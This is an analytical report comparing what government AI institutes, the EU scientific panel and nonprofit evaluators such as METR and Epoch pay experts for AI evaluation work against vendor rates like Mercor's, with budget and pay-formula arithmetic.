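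The European Commission pays experts by the task to review funding applications remotely. Its guidance note divides a working day into ten units of €45 and gives each task a fixed number of units, based on how long it normally takes. An expert who needs 12 hours for a day's worth of tasks therefore earns €37.50 an hour. If the Commission paid for AI evaluation this way, evaluators who took longer because they checked more carefully would earn less per hour.

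The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members earn a fee only for working on tasks that the AI Office requests, either as the rapporteur, who leads the task, or as a contributor. Each task can have one rapporteur and two contributors. Members can also choose to prepare an alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, but apparently they aren't paid for this.

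The regulation doesn't set the fee but refers to Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation. An EU agency that hires experts under that article pays at most €450 a day, according to CINEA's *Experts*, so the panel's rate is probably €56.25 an hour as well.

The panel's independence rules may matter more than its fee. Members can't work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) was stricter, ruling out any contract with a provider, even at the time of applying. Applicants also had to declare any jobs, consultancy and research support over five years from businesses with an interest in the panel's field.

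It isn't clear how these rules apply to work done through vendors. A contractor signs with Mercor rather than with OpenAI, and Mercor may not count as an AI provider. But she would probably have to declare the work, and the Commission could consider it a conflict of interest. An expert with time for both might therefore have to choose between the panel and the vendor work. If she would otherwise have earned the $930 a week that Mercor's contractors average, she would give up nearly $97,000 over two years on the panel.

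Even so, the Commission filled all 60 seats. Its list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and most of the others also work in academia. Their universities pay their salaries, so the fee is only a supplement. Pay evidently isn't decisive for a prestigious advisory post, but it may matter more to someone grading 500 chatbot answers in a week, which does much less for a career.

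### Staff pay at the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for its red team. The top salary is £74,605 in base pay plus a £70,395 "technical allowance", which the institute adds because these jobs are outside the usual civil service pay framework for digital staff. The institute also pays 28.97% of base pay into a pension, or about £21,600 at the top level.

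Divided by the American figure of 2,087 hours, £145,000 a year is about £69 an hour, or £80 including the pension contribution. The allowance shows that a government can nearly double a specialist's pay if it makes an exception. These figures are for staff, and the best British evidence on pay for outside experts is in procurement records.

### One red-teaming contract, recorded twice

In January 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, hired Turing Innovations Limited for red-teaming with human experts. The work ran from 9 February to 21 May 2024, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), a notice on the government's Contracts Finder site. The notice gives two values for the contract, £160,750.23 and £107,166.82. The difference can't be value-added tax, which is 20%, because the larger value is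 exactly 1.5 times the smaller.

A second notice from DSIT, on a site for larger contracts, has the same title and supplier and gives a value of £160,750.23. DSIT explains that a change to the contract took it over the site's threshold, so the two notices describe one engagement. DSIT probably agreed to pay £107,166.82 at first and then increased the contract by half. Adding the two figures together would overstate the spending by two-thirds.

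The records have other problems. DSIT first posted the wrong supplier and company number, and corrected them in April 2024. One notice lists Turing Innovations as a small or medium-sized firm, but the other does not. These errors don't affect the amount, but they are a reason to be careful with totals from such notices.

DSIT didn't hold a competition, stating that for technical reasons only Turing Innovations could supply the service. Perhaps very few organisations could assemble such a team in early 2024, or perhaps DSIT was in a hurry. Either way, a buyer with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power over the price.

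### What £160,750 could buy

Neither notice includes a day rate or the number of experts. For a rough estimate, one can use the prices that another supplier lists for public-sector customers in *G Cloud 14*, a rate card from January 2026. That supplier charges £1,200 a day for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system, and £1,800 for a red-team engagement. At those prices, the contract would buy

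£160,750 ÷ £1,200 ≈ 134 days

£160,750 ÷ £1,800 ≈ 89 days

These are a listed supplier's prices, not the contract's actual rates, and they are about two years newer than the contract. They are for security work, and a virologist or chemist might cost more or less. The estimate assumes that all the money went on people's time and none on software or computing.

At eight hours a day, the contract would cover between 710 and 1,070 hours of work. It ran for about 70 working days, so it could have paid for one or two people full-time, or ten experts for around nine to 13 days each. For comparison, RE-Bench used at most 568 hours of experts' time. The British contract was large enough for a serious study, but not for a standing team of specialists in several fields.

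The same rate card lists penetration testing of AI systems at £1,600 a day, a third more than ordinary penetration testing. This suggests that suppliers expect public bodies to pay more for AI skills, though one supplier's prices aren't enough to establish a general premium.

| Arrangement | Per day | Per hour | Who receives it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US expert appointment, 2026 maximum | $629.84 | $78.73 | Expert | NIST |
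| US expert appointment, GS-15 starting rate | $484.48 | $60.56 | Expert | NIST |
| European Commission outside expert | €450 | €56.25 | Expert | European Commission |
| UK institute staff, top salary | about £556 | about £69 | Employee | AI Security Institute |
| UK supplier, penetration testing | £1,200 | £150 | Supplier | *G Cloud 14* |
| UK supplier, AI penetration testing | £1,600 | £200 | Supplier | *G Cloud 14* |
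| UK supplier, red-team engagement | £1,800 | £225 | Supplier | *G Cloud 14* |
| UK supplier, AI consultancy | £2,000 | £250 | Supplier | *G Cloud 14* |

### Eighteen bidders for an evaluation contract

By July 2025 the British institute had a choice of suppliers for at least some kinds of work. It wanted a partner to research and evaluate what AI models can do in cybersecurity and when acting on their own. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won the contract, which is worth £5 million, twice the first estimate of £2.5 million.

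Eighteen bids make it unlikely that labs have left nobody for governments to hire. But the bids show only that there were enough firms, not enough experts, because a firm can bid before it has recruited everyone it needs, and several bidders may have been counting on the same few people. The contract also covers cybersecurity and autonomous AI, where many consultancies already operate, so the number of bids is weak evidence that 18 firms would compete to supply toxicologists.

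The institute scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. A bidder that got half the marks for price would lose ten points out of 100, and could make them up by scoring about 14 percentage points higher on quality. A firm could therefore propose expensive specialists and still win, if the assessors could recognise their quality from a written bid.

The institute can also pay for outside work through grants. It launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Grants can attract academics who would never join a consultancy, but they suit research better than urgent tests of new models.

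### Where contracts fall short

Contracts can be slow to arrange, although the evidence is mixed. Turing Innovations started work only ten days after DSIT awarded it the contract, a speed DSIT achieved by skipping the competition. A competition with 18 bidders takes longer, because the institute has to wait for the bids and then score them. Setting up a panel of individuals can also take a long time. The Commission adopted the rules for its scientific panel in March 2025 but couldn't choose among the applicants until applications closed in mid-September. Labs may release several models in that time. It is probably sensible to have contracts and panels in place before a model arrives, as both the institute and the Commission now do.

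Security clearance can add to the delay. The British institute can't appoint staff until they pass a criminal record check and a baseline security check, and it strongly prefers people who are eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. The Commission requires clearance before it signs a contract for work with classified information. Experts who test whether a model could help build a weapon seem especially likely to need clearance, and they are among the hardest to find.

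Clearance lowers an expert's effective hourly rate if the time it takes is unpaid, just as unpaid screening does at a vendor. Suppose a chemist works for two days at the American maximum and spends another six unpaid hours on forms and interviews. She earns $1,259.68 for 22 hours, or about $57 an hour. The effect is worst for institutes that need many people for only a day or two each.

The British institute also offers its staff pre-release access to several leading models and the chance to work with national security experts, which a vendor would struggle to match however much it paid. Some specialists may accept the wait for clearance and the lower pay to do this work, though it isn't clear that an outside expert on a ten-day contract would get the same access.

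Supplier margins are harder to assess because the published records don't include what experts receive. If a British supplier kept 35% of its price, roughly the estimate for Mercor, an expert billed at £1,200 a day would receive £780 (£97.50 an hour), and one billed at £1,800 would receive £1,170 (about £146 an hour). The supplier's own salaried employees might receive much less.

An institute can therefore pay more per hour than a lab does while the expert earns less. At $1.33 to the pound, £150 an hour is about $200, more than the $157 to $183 that a lab probably pays Mercor for a contractor on the average rate. But if the British supplier passed on only half, the expert would get $100 an hour, compared with $110 from Mercor. The institute could prevent this by setting a minimum rate for experts in its contracts, or at least ask bidders what they plan to pay.

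An institute could even buy experts' time from Mercor, as the unnamed client for Mercor's human baselines does. But AI labs provide most of Mercor's revenue, so the institute's staffing would depend on a firm that has a strong financial reason not to upset the companies being tested.

### The institutes' budgets

DSIT (2025) planned to give the British institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, enough to "maintain current operations". In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million but did not specify the period it covers (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

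The four years at £60 million and the new money add up to £360 million, the figure the New York Times gave for the institute's funding, so that figure probably covers several years. Spread evenly over four years, it would be £90 million a year.

The same announcement includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab will presumably need some of the biologists the institute wants for testing models, so part of the competition for them may soon come from within the British government.

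AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. That ratio is consistent with the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned for the British institute, excluding the new money. The article also reports that CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

But CAISI's $10 million budget is enough for a small panel of experts. If a physician can produce 30 of NOHARM's ratings in an hour, all 12,747 would take about 425 hours, or 53 working days. At the federal maximum of $78.73 an hour, that would cost roughly $33,500, about a third of 1% of the budget. Writing the cases and running the study would cost more. For a study of that size, CAISI is more likely to have trouble finding physicians willing to work at that rate than finding the money to pay them.

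CAISI also has problems unrelated to pay. AP reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials. A specialist who would accept a lower rate to help inform the public has less reason to do so if nobody outside the government will see the results.

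Congress may increase CAISI's budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill proposes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and House Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Ten times the budget would pay for many more days of experts' time, but unless Congress also made an exception to the limit of $629.84 a day, CAISI would have to go through suppliers to offer specialists more.

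## What nonprofit evaluators can pay

The federal limit of $629.84 a day doesn't apply to nonprofits, which can offer experts as much as their donors' money allows. METR is the best-documented case. Under the terms it advertised in early 2025, an engineer who completed an eight-hour task in the average time earned at least $1,200, almost twice what a federal agency can normally pay for a day.

### METR's pay formula

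METR offered baseliners $100 an hour and said it might pay more to people with unusual skill or experience. Anyone who completed a task successfully also got $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average. The fastest successful baseliner got another $100 per average hour. If t is the time a baseliner spends and T is the average time, then

failed attempt = $100 × t

successful attempt = $100 × t + $50 × T

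fastest successful attempt = $100 × t + $150 × T

For a task that takes eight hours on average, someone who fails after eight hours normally gets $800. Someone who succeeds in eight hours gets $1,200, or $150 an hour. If the fastest person takes six hours, she gets $600 for her time and $1,200 in bonuses, for a total of $1,800, or $300 an hour. This is more than the $250 an hour that the advertised rate and bonuses add up to, because the bonuses depend on the average time rather than her own.

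A baseliner who fails can earn more than $800 if everyone else fails too, because the baseliners then split the bonus equally. METR didn't specify which bonus, but if it meant the $800 for the fastest attempt, three people who each failed after eight hours would get about $1,067 apiece. On tasks with a graded score, the speed bonus goes to the highest scorer rather than the fastest.

Failure is common enough to affect average pay. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, used 558 attempts at its longer tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. Suppose six people each spend eight hours on an eight-hour task, and three succeed. METR would pay $4,800 in base pay, $1,200 in bonuses for success and $800 for the fastest attempt. The total is $6,800 for 48 hours of work, or about $142 an hour.

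Three of the six would earn $100 an hour, two would earn $150 and one would earn $250. None of them could know their rate in advance, so an engineer might reasonably prefer a fixed offer of $120 an hour, even though METR's average is $142.

The speed bonus fixes a weakness in hourly pay, which on its own would reward baseliners for working slowly and make tasks look harder than they are. A baseliner who finishes an eight-hour task two hours sooner loses $200 in base pay but could win $800. Those with no real chance of being fastest still gain $100 from every extra hour, so the bonus works best on the strongest baseliners.

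METR's other terms were fairly generous. It paid for the skills test, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours, so screening didn't lower a baseliner's effective hourly rate much. Baseliners could work whenever they liked, but had to complete at least 16 hours by the end of January. METR offered the same rate to people anywhere in the world, which would make the work a much better offer in Manila than in San Francisco.

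METR had recently raised its pay, but the advertisement didn't include the old rate. Kwa and colleagues used baselines totaling 2,529 hours and spent at least $150,000 on baselines. If they spent close to $150,000 and that covered all those hours, METR had been paying an average of about $59 an hour. This estimate is rough, because the spending may have been well over $150,000 or may not have covered every attempt.

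### Bounties for building tasks

METR had also paid outsiders to build the tasks. In an early appeal, it asked for software containing bugs that would take an experienced programmer at least six hours to fix. It paid $60 an hour, with a $200 minimum, for the time spent putting the software into its format, and nothing for submissions that missed its requirements. The hourly rate was well below the $100 to $200 that METR assumed an engineer fixing such a bug would earn. METR also invited people who wanted a higher rate to get in touch, which suggests it wasn't sure what rate would attract contributors.

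METR started a broader bounty in December 2023, paying $200 for a detailed specification of a task. From February 2024, it paid three times the estimated cost of having a person do the task to anyone who built a working version. The builder of a task that would take an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour would therefore earn $3,000. METR might add 50%, for a total of $4,500, if the task tested an important ability that its collection didn't cover well.

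Builders had to find someone else to attempt the task and check it for errors, and they shared the payment with that person. If a tester took ten hours at $100 an hour, the builder of a $3,000 task would keep $2,000, which is $100 an hour for 20 hours of building or $50 an hour for 40. The builder therefore earned less per hour if either the building or the testing took longer than expected, whereas a baseliner later got base pay even for a failed attempt.

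METR paid much less for ideas and referrals. It gave people a 10% chance of $200, worth $20 on average, for an idea that it developed into a full specification or for referring someone who submitted a successful task. Mercor offers up to $480 for referring a machine-learning engineer, or up to 24 times as much. METR also offered some contributors other benefits, including an acknowledgement in its paper, possible co-authorship and a faster route to a job.

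Under the 2025 formula, baselining a task with six ten-hour attempts, three of them successful, would cost $8,500. That is about two to three times what METR had paid to have a ten-hour task built.

| Work for METR | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a hard debugging task | $60 an hour or $200, whichever is more | before the December 2023 bounty |
| Task specification | $200 | from December 2023 |
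| Working ten-hour task | $3,000 to $4,500 | from February 2024 |
| Baselining | $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 | early 2025 |
| Developers' own projects, first study | $150 an hour | February to June 2025 |
| Developers' own projects, second study | $50 an hour | from August 2025 |
| Task development, checking and baselining | not listed | August 2026 |

The developers also benefited from progress on their own projects. Baseliners get no such benefit from a task that METR has invented, so $50 an hour would probably attract fewer of them.

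METR's current pay rate for contractors doesn't seem to be public. A job-board copy of its advertisement for a *Task Development Engineer*, from August 2026, lists no pay. It describes a fully remote contract to build tasks, check other people's tasks, and baseline and score them. Applicants need several years of software engineering and experience building difficult AI evaluations, whereas the 2025 advertisement required only a good result on a sample task.

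The closest recent figure comes from a METR study of when AI agents become more expensive than people. According to The Decoder, METR valued skilled human work at $150 an hour. This is an assumption rather than a pay offer, but METR presumably doesn't expect to hire experts for much less if it uses that figure in its own calculations.

### Staff salaries

METR is much clearer about what it pays employees. Its *Careers* page promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and a copy of its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job posting says exceptional researchers could earn much more than the stated range. METR also pays applicants for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions.

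METR's claim covers only base salaries. It doesn't cover contractor pay or the shares that labs give their staff, which can be worth a lot more than their salaries. METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 is about $241 an hour over a 2,087-hour work year, while a baseliner could expect an average of $142 an hour in 2025. METR can apparently match a lab's salary for a researcher it badly wants, but there is no evidence that it tries to match the highest vendor rates for contractors.

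Some evaluation work also needs staff rather than contractors. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few outside engineers could make that judgment, so a test like this takes up the time of METR's most expensive staff.

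Employees also have to manage the contractors. In April 2025 METR was hiring a Human Data Lead and an engineer for its "human data pipeline". Their salaries add to the cost of each hour of baselining, on top of the contractor's rate.

### How many hours a budget buys

METR uses only successful attempts to work out how long a task takes, because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, according to a January 2026 note from METR. But it has to pay for the failures as well. Suppose an evaluator wants N tasks with k successful baselines for each, every attempt takes L hours whether or not it succeeds, and a share p of attempts succeed. It then needs to buy

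hours = N × k × L ÷ p

For thirty 16-hour tasks with three successful baselines each and a 50% success rate, this is

30 × 3 × 16 ÷ 0.5 = 2,880 hours

This work would take 2,880 hours, more than all the baselining in Kwa and colleagues' paper, which covered 148 tasks. It would cost $432,000 at $150 an hour or $720,000 at $250. Under METR's 2025 formula, with six attempts at each task, it would cost $408,000.

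An evaluator with $432,000 could afford all 30 tasks at $150 an hour, but only 18 if demand from labs pushed the rate up to $250. Nothing in METR's accounts of its work shows that this has happened.

The estimate also depends on how often people fail and how long they spend on failed attempts. If they give up halfway through, the study needs 2,160 hours, a quarter less than the estimate. If only one attempt in four succeeds, and failures again take the full 16 hours, it needs 5,760 hours, twice the estimate. Better baseliners might therefore be worth a higher rate. For a 16-hour task, a usable result costs $4,000 from someone who charges $250 an hour and always succeeds, but $4,800 from someone who charges $150 and succeeds half the time, because the evaluator has to pay the second person for two attempts on average.

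Longer tasks raise the cost much faster than higher rates do. The table varies only the length of the thirty tasks. Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours, the longest length shown, as a month of work.

| Length of each task | Hours to buy | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,440 | $216,000 | $360,000 |
| 16 hours | 2,880 | $432,000 | $720,000 |
| 40 hours | 7,200 | $1,080,000 | $1,800,000 |
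| 167 hours | 30,060 | $4,509,000 | $7,515,000 |

Raising the hourly rate from $150 to $250 increases the cost by two-thirds, while moving from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones multiplies it by more than ten. Month-long tasks may also be impractical at any price. A contractor working 20 hours a week would need more than eight weeks to finish one, and half of those who tried would fail.

### How METR limited its spending

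In the same January 2026 note, a main author on METR's time-horizon paper called both building tasks and baselining them "super expensive", so the team kept both to the minimum it needed. Twenty-one tasks had only researchers' estimates of how long a person would take, and the tasks that did have baselines had only a few each. The author later acknowledged that most of the longer tasks lacked baselines.

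This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because an evaluator can sensibly decide not to buy more of an expert's time even when it has the money. The author reports that adding random errors to the baseline times made little difference to the overall trend, so extra attempts at the same tasks would have added little. With one successful baseline per task instead of three, the thirty-task study would need 960 hours and cost $144,000 at $150 an hour.

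More ambitious measurements don't allow the same savings. The author estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. For just one range, getting three successful baselines for each of 300 16-hour tasks would cost $4.32 million at $150 an hour. METR could save money by having fewer people attempt each task, but it would still have to build all 300.

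Evaluators can also save money by using work that people have already done. For its July 2026 cost comparison, METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, The Decoder reports. Using existing work was far cheaper than hiring people to repeat it, but METR considers the estimate very uncertain.

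Other benchmark makers have economised too. In its post on the study, METR (2026) observes that most good tests of whether AI agents can improve training algorithms have no human baseline, or only one at eight or 40 hours. METR's November update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people well over 40 hours, far longer than its original tasks. METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers estimates and baselines together in an appendix on task difficulty.

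### METR's money

Donations pay for most of METR's work. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has more recently secured around $71 million in commitments over six months.

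Charity databases give a rough idea of METR's size. Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* puts METR's 2025 operating budget at around $8.2 million, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* puts its annual revenue at $14 million. Budget and revenue are different measures, and the figures may come from different years.

The thirty-task study would cost about 5% of an $8.2 million budget at $150 an hour and 9% at $250. With month-long tasks, it would cost 55% at the lower rate and 92% at the higher. An organisation of METR's size in 2025 could easily have afforded the original study but not the one with month-long tasks. The new commitments change this, since even the most expensive version in the table would cost about 11% of $71 million.

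METR's spending on staff also suggests that it could afford more baselining. One researcher on $503,000 a year costs more than the 2,880-hour study at $150 an hour. Its shortage of researchers may limit baselining more than money does, because METR needs them to design tasks before contractors can attempt them.

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. The second rule may now be costing it large donations. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so some of its staff presumably have a lot more to give away. METR does accept free use of the companies' models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the companies provide it in exchange for help with testing. This saves METR money that it can spend on people, but no lab pays METR's baseliners directly.

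Governments also contribute. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If any of the institute's money goes towards baseliners' pay, they are paid partly from public funds but are not subject to the limits on government pay.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, has by contrast taken a lab's money to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that have to be written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as the client for developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025. Some of OpenAI's money therefore probably went to at least some of the mathematicians, though the list doesn't give the contract's value or the fee per problem.

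In this case a lab gave a nonprofit evaluator money to hire experts rather than taking them away. Mathematicians who would have turned down a badly paid academic project may have joined because OpenAI was paying. But OpenAI was also helping to fund a benchmark that tests its own models.

OpenAI has continued to pay for work on FrontierMath. In 2026 it commissioned an audit of the benchmark's data and a verifier for a related project, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Google DeepMind paid Epoch that year to evaluate the lab's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. Labs can therefore pay for writing a benchmark, checking it and running it on their own systems, and each can create paid work for experts.

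Epoch tries to limit how much this money influences its work. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will be public. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and any agreement that gives companies access to data. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research, so a lab's contract can help pay for work that the lab didn't choose.

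Nonprofits also hire each other. In 2025, METR hired Epoch for work on a software engineering benchmark. A donation to METR can therefore pay for expert work at Epoch, and METR's own contractor rates don't reflect everything it spends on such work.

Epoch also has donors who could pay for experts without a lab's help. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 467 hours of a mathematician's time. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of the open-problems project in December 2025. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, bringing its grants to Epoch since June 2022 to nearly $48 million. One per cent of the October grant would pay for about 1,500 hours at the same rate.

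## How the offers compare and which experts accept them

The table compares vendors' advertised rates with the closest evaluator rate in each field, but many of the pairs aren't closely comparable. METR's latest public rate for baseliners is nearly two years older than the vendors' rates. For most professions outside engineering, no evaluator seems to have published a rate, so the table uses $78.73 an hour, the most that a US federal agency such as CAISI can normally pay an expert it hires directly.

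| Field | Vendor pay per hour | Evaluator pay per hour | Gap or mismatch | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | up to $120 (October 2026) | $100 plus bonuses (early 2025) | Nearly two years apart | PYMNTS, METR |
| Machine-learning practitioners | $70 to $120 (October 2026) | $100 plus bonuses (early 2025) | Nearly two years apart | Mercor, METR |
| Cybersecurity specialists | none found | $100 plus bonuses (early 2025) | No vendor rate | METR |
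| Physicians | $110 to $250 (September 2026) | up to $78.73 (2026) | Federal limit, not an actual offer | Dagens PS, NIST |
| Lawyers | $60 to $150 (September 2026) | up to $78.73 (2026) | Federal limit, not an actual offer | Dagens PS, NIST |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 (October 2026) | up to $78.73 (2026) | Federal limit, not an actual offer | PYMNTS, NIST |
| Finance experts | $60 to $180 (September 2026) | up to $78.73 (2026) | Federal limit, not an actual offer | Dagens PS, NIST |
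| Condensed-matter physicists | up to $170 (October 2026) | up to $78.73 (2026) | Federal limit, not an actual offer | PYMNTS, NIST |
| Biologists, chemists and mathematicians | none confirmed | up to $78.73 (2026) | No vendor rate | NIST |

Vendors offer physicians more than a federal agency can. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's advertisements for physicians offer from $110 an hour, 40% above the federal limit, to $250, more than three times the limit. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* also gives $250 as the most a dermatologist can earn, and Mercor's advertisements make that figure more credible.

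The gap is smaller for many lawyers. Mercor's range for them starts at $60, and Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, told Fast Company that his legal projects start at about $80 an hour. A lawyer earning that rate would make almost the same at an American agency that paid the maximum, though agencies often start people well below it.

For engineers, METR's offer in early 2025 was at least as good as several vendor listings from late 2026. Its base rate of $100 an hour was above the middle of Mercor's range for machine-learning work, and with bonuses its baseliners could expect to average about $142, more than the top of that range. METR also paid people to take its skills test, whereas Dagens PS reports that contractors on Reddit complain of unpaid tests at AI training companies.

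This comparison is less reliable because the figures are from different dates, and METR may pay baseliners more or less now. The offer closest in date to METR's figure is Mercor's general advertisement from about mid-2025, which had a top rate of $140. METR's average from a few months earlier was slightly higher, but the advertisement wasn't for engineers.

A good hourly rate may also add up to little income. METR asked baseliners for at least 16 hours, worth about $2,270 at the average rate. Mercor's contractors average about $930 a week, so someone who kept earning that much would pass $2,270 in the third week. An engineer who wants steady income could reasonably choose Mercor's lower rate, although Mercor doesn't promise that the work will last.

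### A model of one expert's choice

An expert who has time for only one job joins the evaluator if

e + m ≥ v

where e is the evaluator's hourly pay and v is the vendor's hourly offer. The mission value, m, is what she would give up per hour, in dollars, to do the evaluator's work instead of the vendor's. It includes wanting AI to be safer, but also simply finding the tasks more interesting.

Suppose vendors offer $70 an hour to a junior expert, $120 to a mid-level one and $250 to a senior one, and each expert has a mission value of $30. The evaluator can pay everyone $100, or pay $100, $150 and $250 according to skill.

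| Expert | Vendor offer | Flat pay plus mission value | Choice | Pay by skill plus mission value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | $70 | $130 | evaluator | $130 | evaluator |
| Middle | $120 | $130 | evaluator | $180 | evaluator |
| Senior | $250 | $130 | vendor | $280 | evaluator |

At the flat rate, only the senior expert leaves, and she is the one the evaluator would want for the hardest cases. To keep her with a flat rate, the evaluator would have to pay everyone $220 an hour, or $660 for an hour from all three experts. Paying by skill costs $500 for the same hours. If the evaluator knew the lowest rate each expert would accept, it could get all three for $350, by paying them $40, $90 and $220.

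How many experts leave an evaluator depends on how widely vendors' offers vary, which differs by field. Mercor's offers for machine-learning work go up to $120, so an evaluator that paid a flat $100 would keep all of those experts if they valued its mission at $30. With the same pay and mission value, it would keep only the physicians whose vendor offers were $130 or less. The model therefore predicts that evaluators lose their best people much more in medicine than in software.

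The model also assumes that vendors pay more to people who would make better evaluators. This is probably true within a field, but less so between fields, since rates partly depend on what a lab wants its AI to learn next. A lab that needs dermatologists this month may pay an average one more than an excellent paediatrician.

For some experts, an evaluator's main competitor is their regular job rather than a vendor. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who also works for Mercor, says its hourly rate equals his medical pay, according to Dagens PS. If Mercor closed, an evaluator that wanted an hour of his working day would still have to compete with his medical job. A physician who earns $150 an hour at a hospital would probably turn down $78.73 from CAISI even if there were no vendors. Labs make her harder to recruit only if they offer more than her other work, so v should be the better of the lab's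 offer and her other work.

METR added bonuses for success and speed rather than paying a flat rate. The bonuses produced the same three rates as in the example, so METR could pay roughly by skill without deciding in advance who was senior.

Only the fastest person on a task earns the speed bonus, so the bonus works best when METR has few strong people. Suppose a senior engineer always succeeds and takes six hours on a task that averages eight. She earns $300 an hour if she wins the bonus and about $167 if she doesn't. With a mission value of $30 an hour, she has to win at least 40% of the time for METR to match a vendor's $250 an hour. If METR recruited four engineers this good for the same task, each would win a quarter of the time and average $200 an hour, and all four would do better at the vendor.

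Vendors seem to offer software engineers closer to $120, so METR probably didn't have this problem, but an evaluator that used the same scheme to recruit physicians might.

### What the mission is worth

The $30 in the example is a guess. No one seems to have surveyed specialists about why they accept AI work, so the only evidence is what individuals have told reporters.

Several contractors took AI training work because they couldn't find anything better. Katie Williams, a trained video editor in Houston, applied to Mercor for what looked like an editing job at up to $45 an hour. She has since spent about six months captioning and rating video clips. She told Mint that her co-workers don't feel great about training AI but think their job prospects are limited. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years, spent months applying for full-time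 work without success.

People in this position would presumably accept a similar rate from an evaluator, even if they didn't care about its mission. But evaluators have little use for video editors, and physicians and engineers usually have other options.

A Mercor spokeswoman gave Mint a different reason, saying that many experts feel responsible for putting their knowledge into the models so that the results are accurate. Mercor has an interest in presenting its contractors this way, but Chiao, the former Stanford teacher of emergency medicine, gave much the same reason for working with the company. An expert who thinks that training a chatbot does as much good as testing one has a mission value of zero. If all three experts in the example thought so, the evaluator would lose the middle expert as well as the senior one by offering a flat $100.

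Hiring experts through a vendor can also hide an evaluator's mission from them. Mercor's advertisement for human baseliners doesn't name the client. An engineer who doesn't know she would be working for an independent evaluator has no reason to accept lower pay. If the client is an evaluator, it might recruit better people at the same rate by letting Mercor name it.

The length of the job probably matters too. A senior expert who gives up $150 an hour for one eight-hour day loses $1,200, which she might think of as a donation. At 20 hours a week for six months, she would lose $78,000. So evaluators can probably rely on goodwill more for a few days' work than for the much longer tasks METR now wants.

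An evaluator could estimate mission value directly by asking experts for the lowest hourly rate they would accept for ten hours of grading a chatbot's answers for a lab, and the lowest they would accept for the same work for an independent evaluator. The difference would be m, though people may overstate in a survey how much pay they would give up for a good cause.

### Experts who can do both jobs

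Many contractors can hold more than one job. Melania Poonacha, a paediatric hospitalist in San Francisco, does 10 hours of AI work a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). EconoTimes describes a radiologist who does data work alongside medical work. An evaluator might hope to hire such people for some of their remaining hours.

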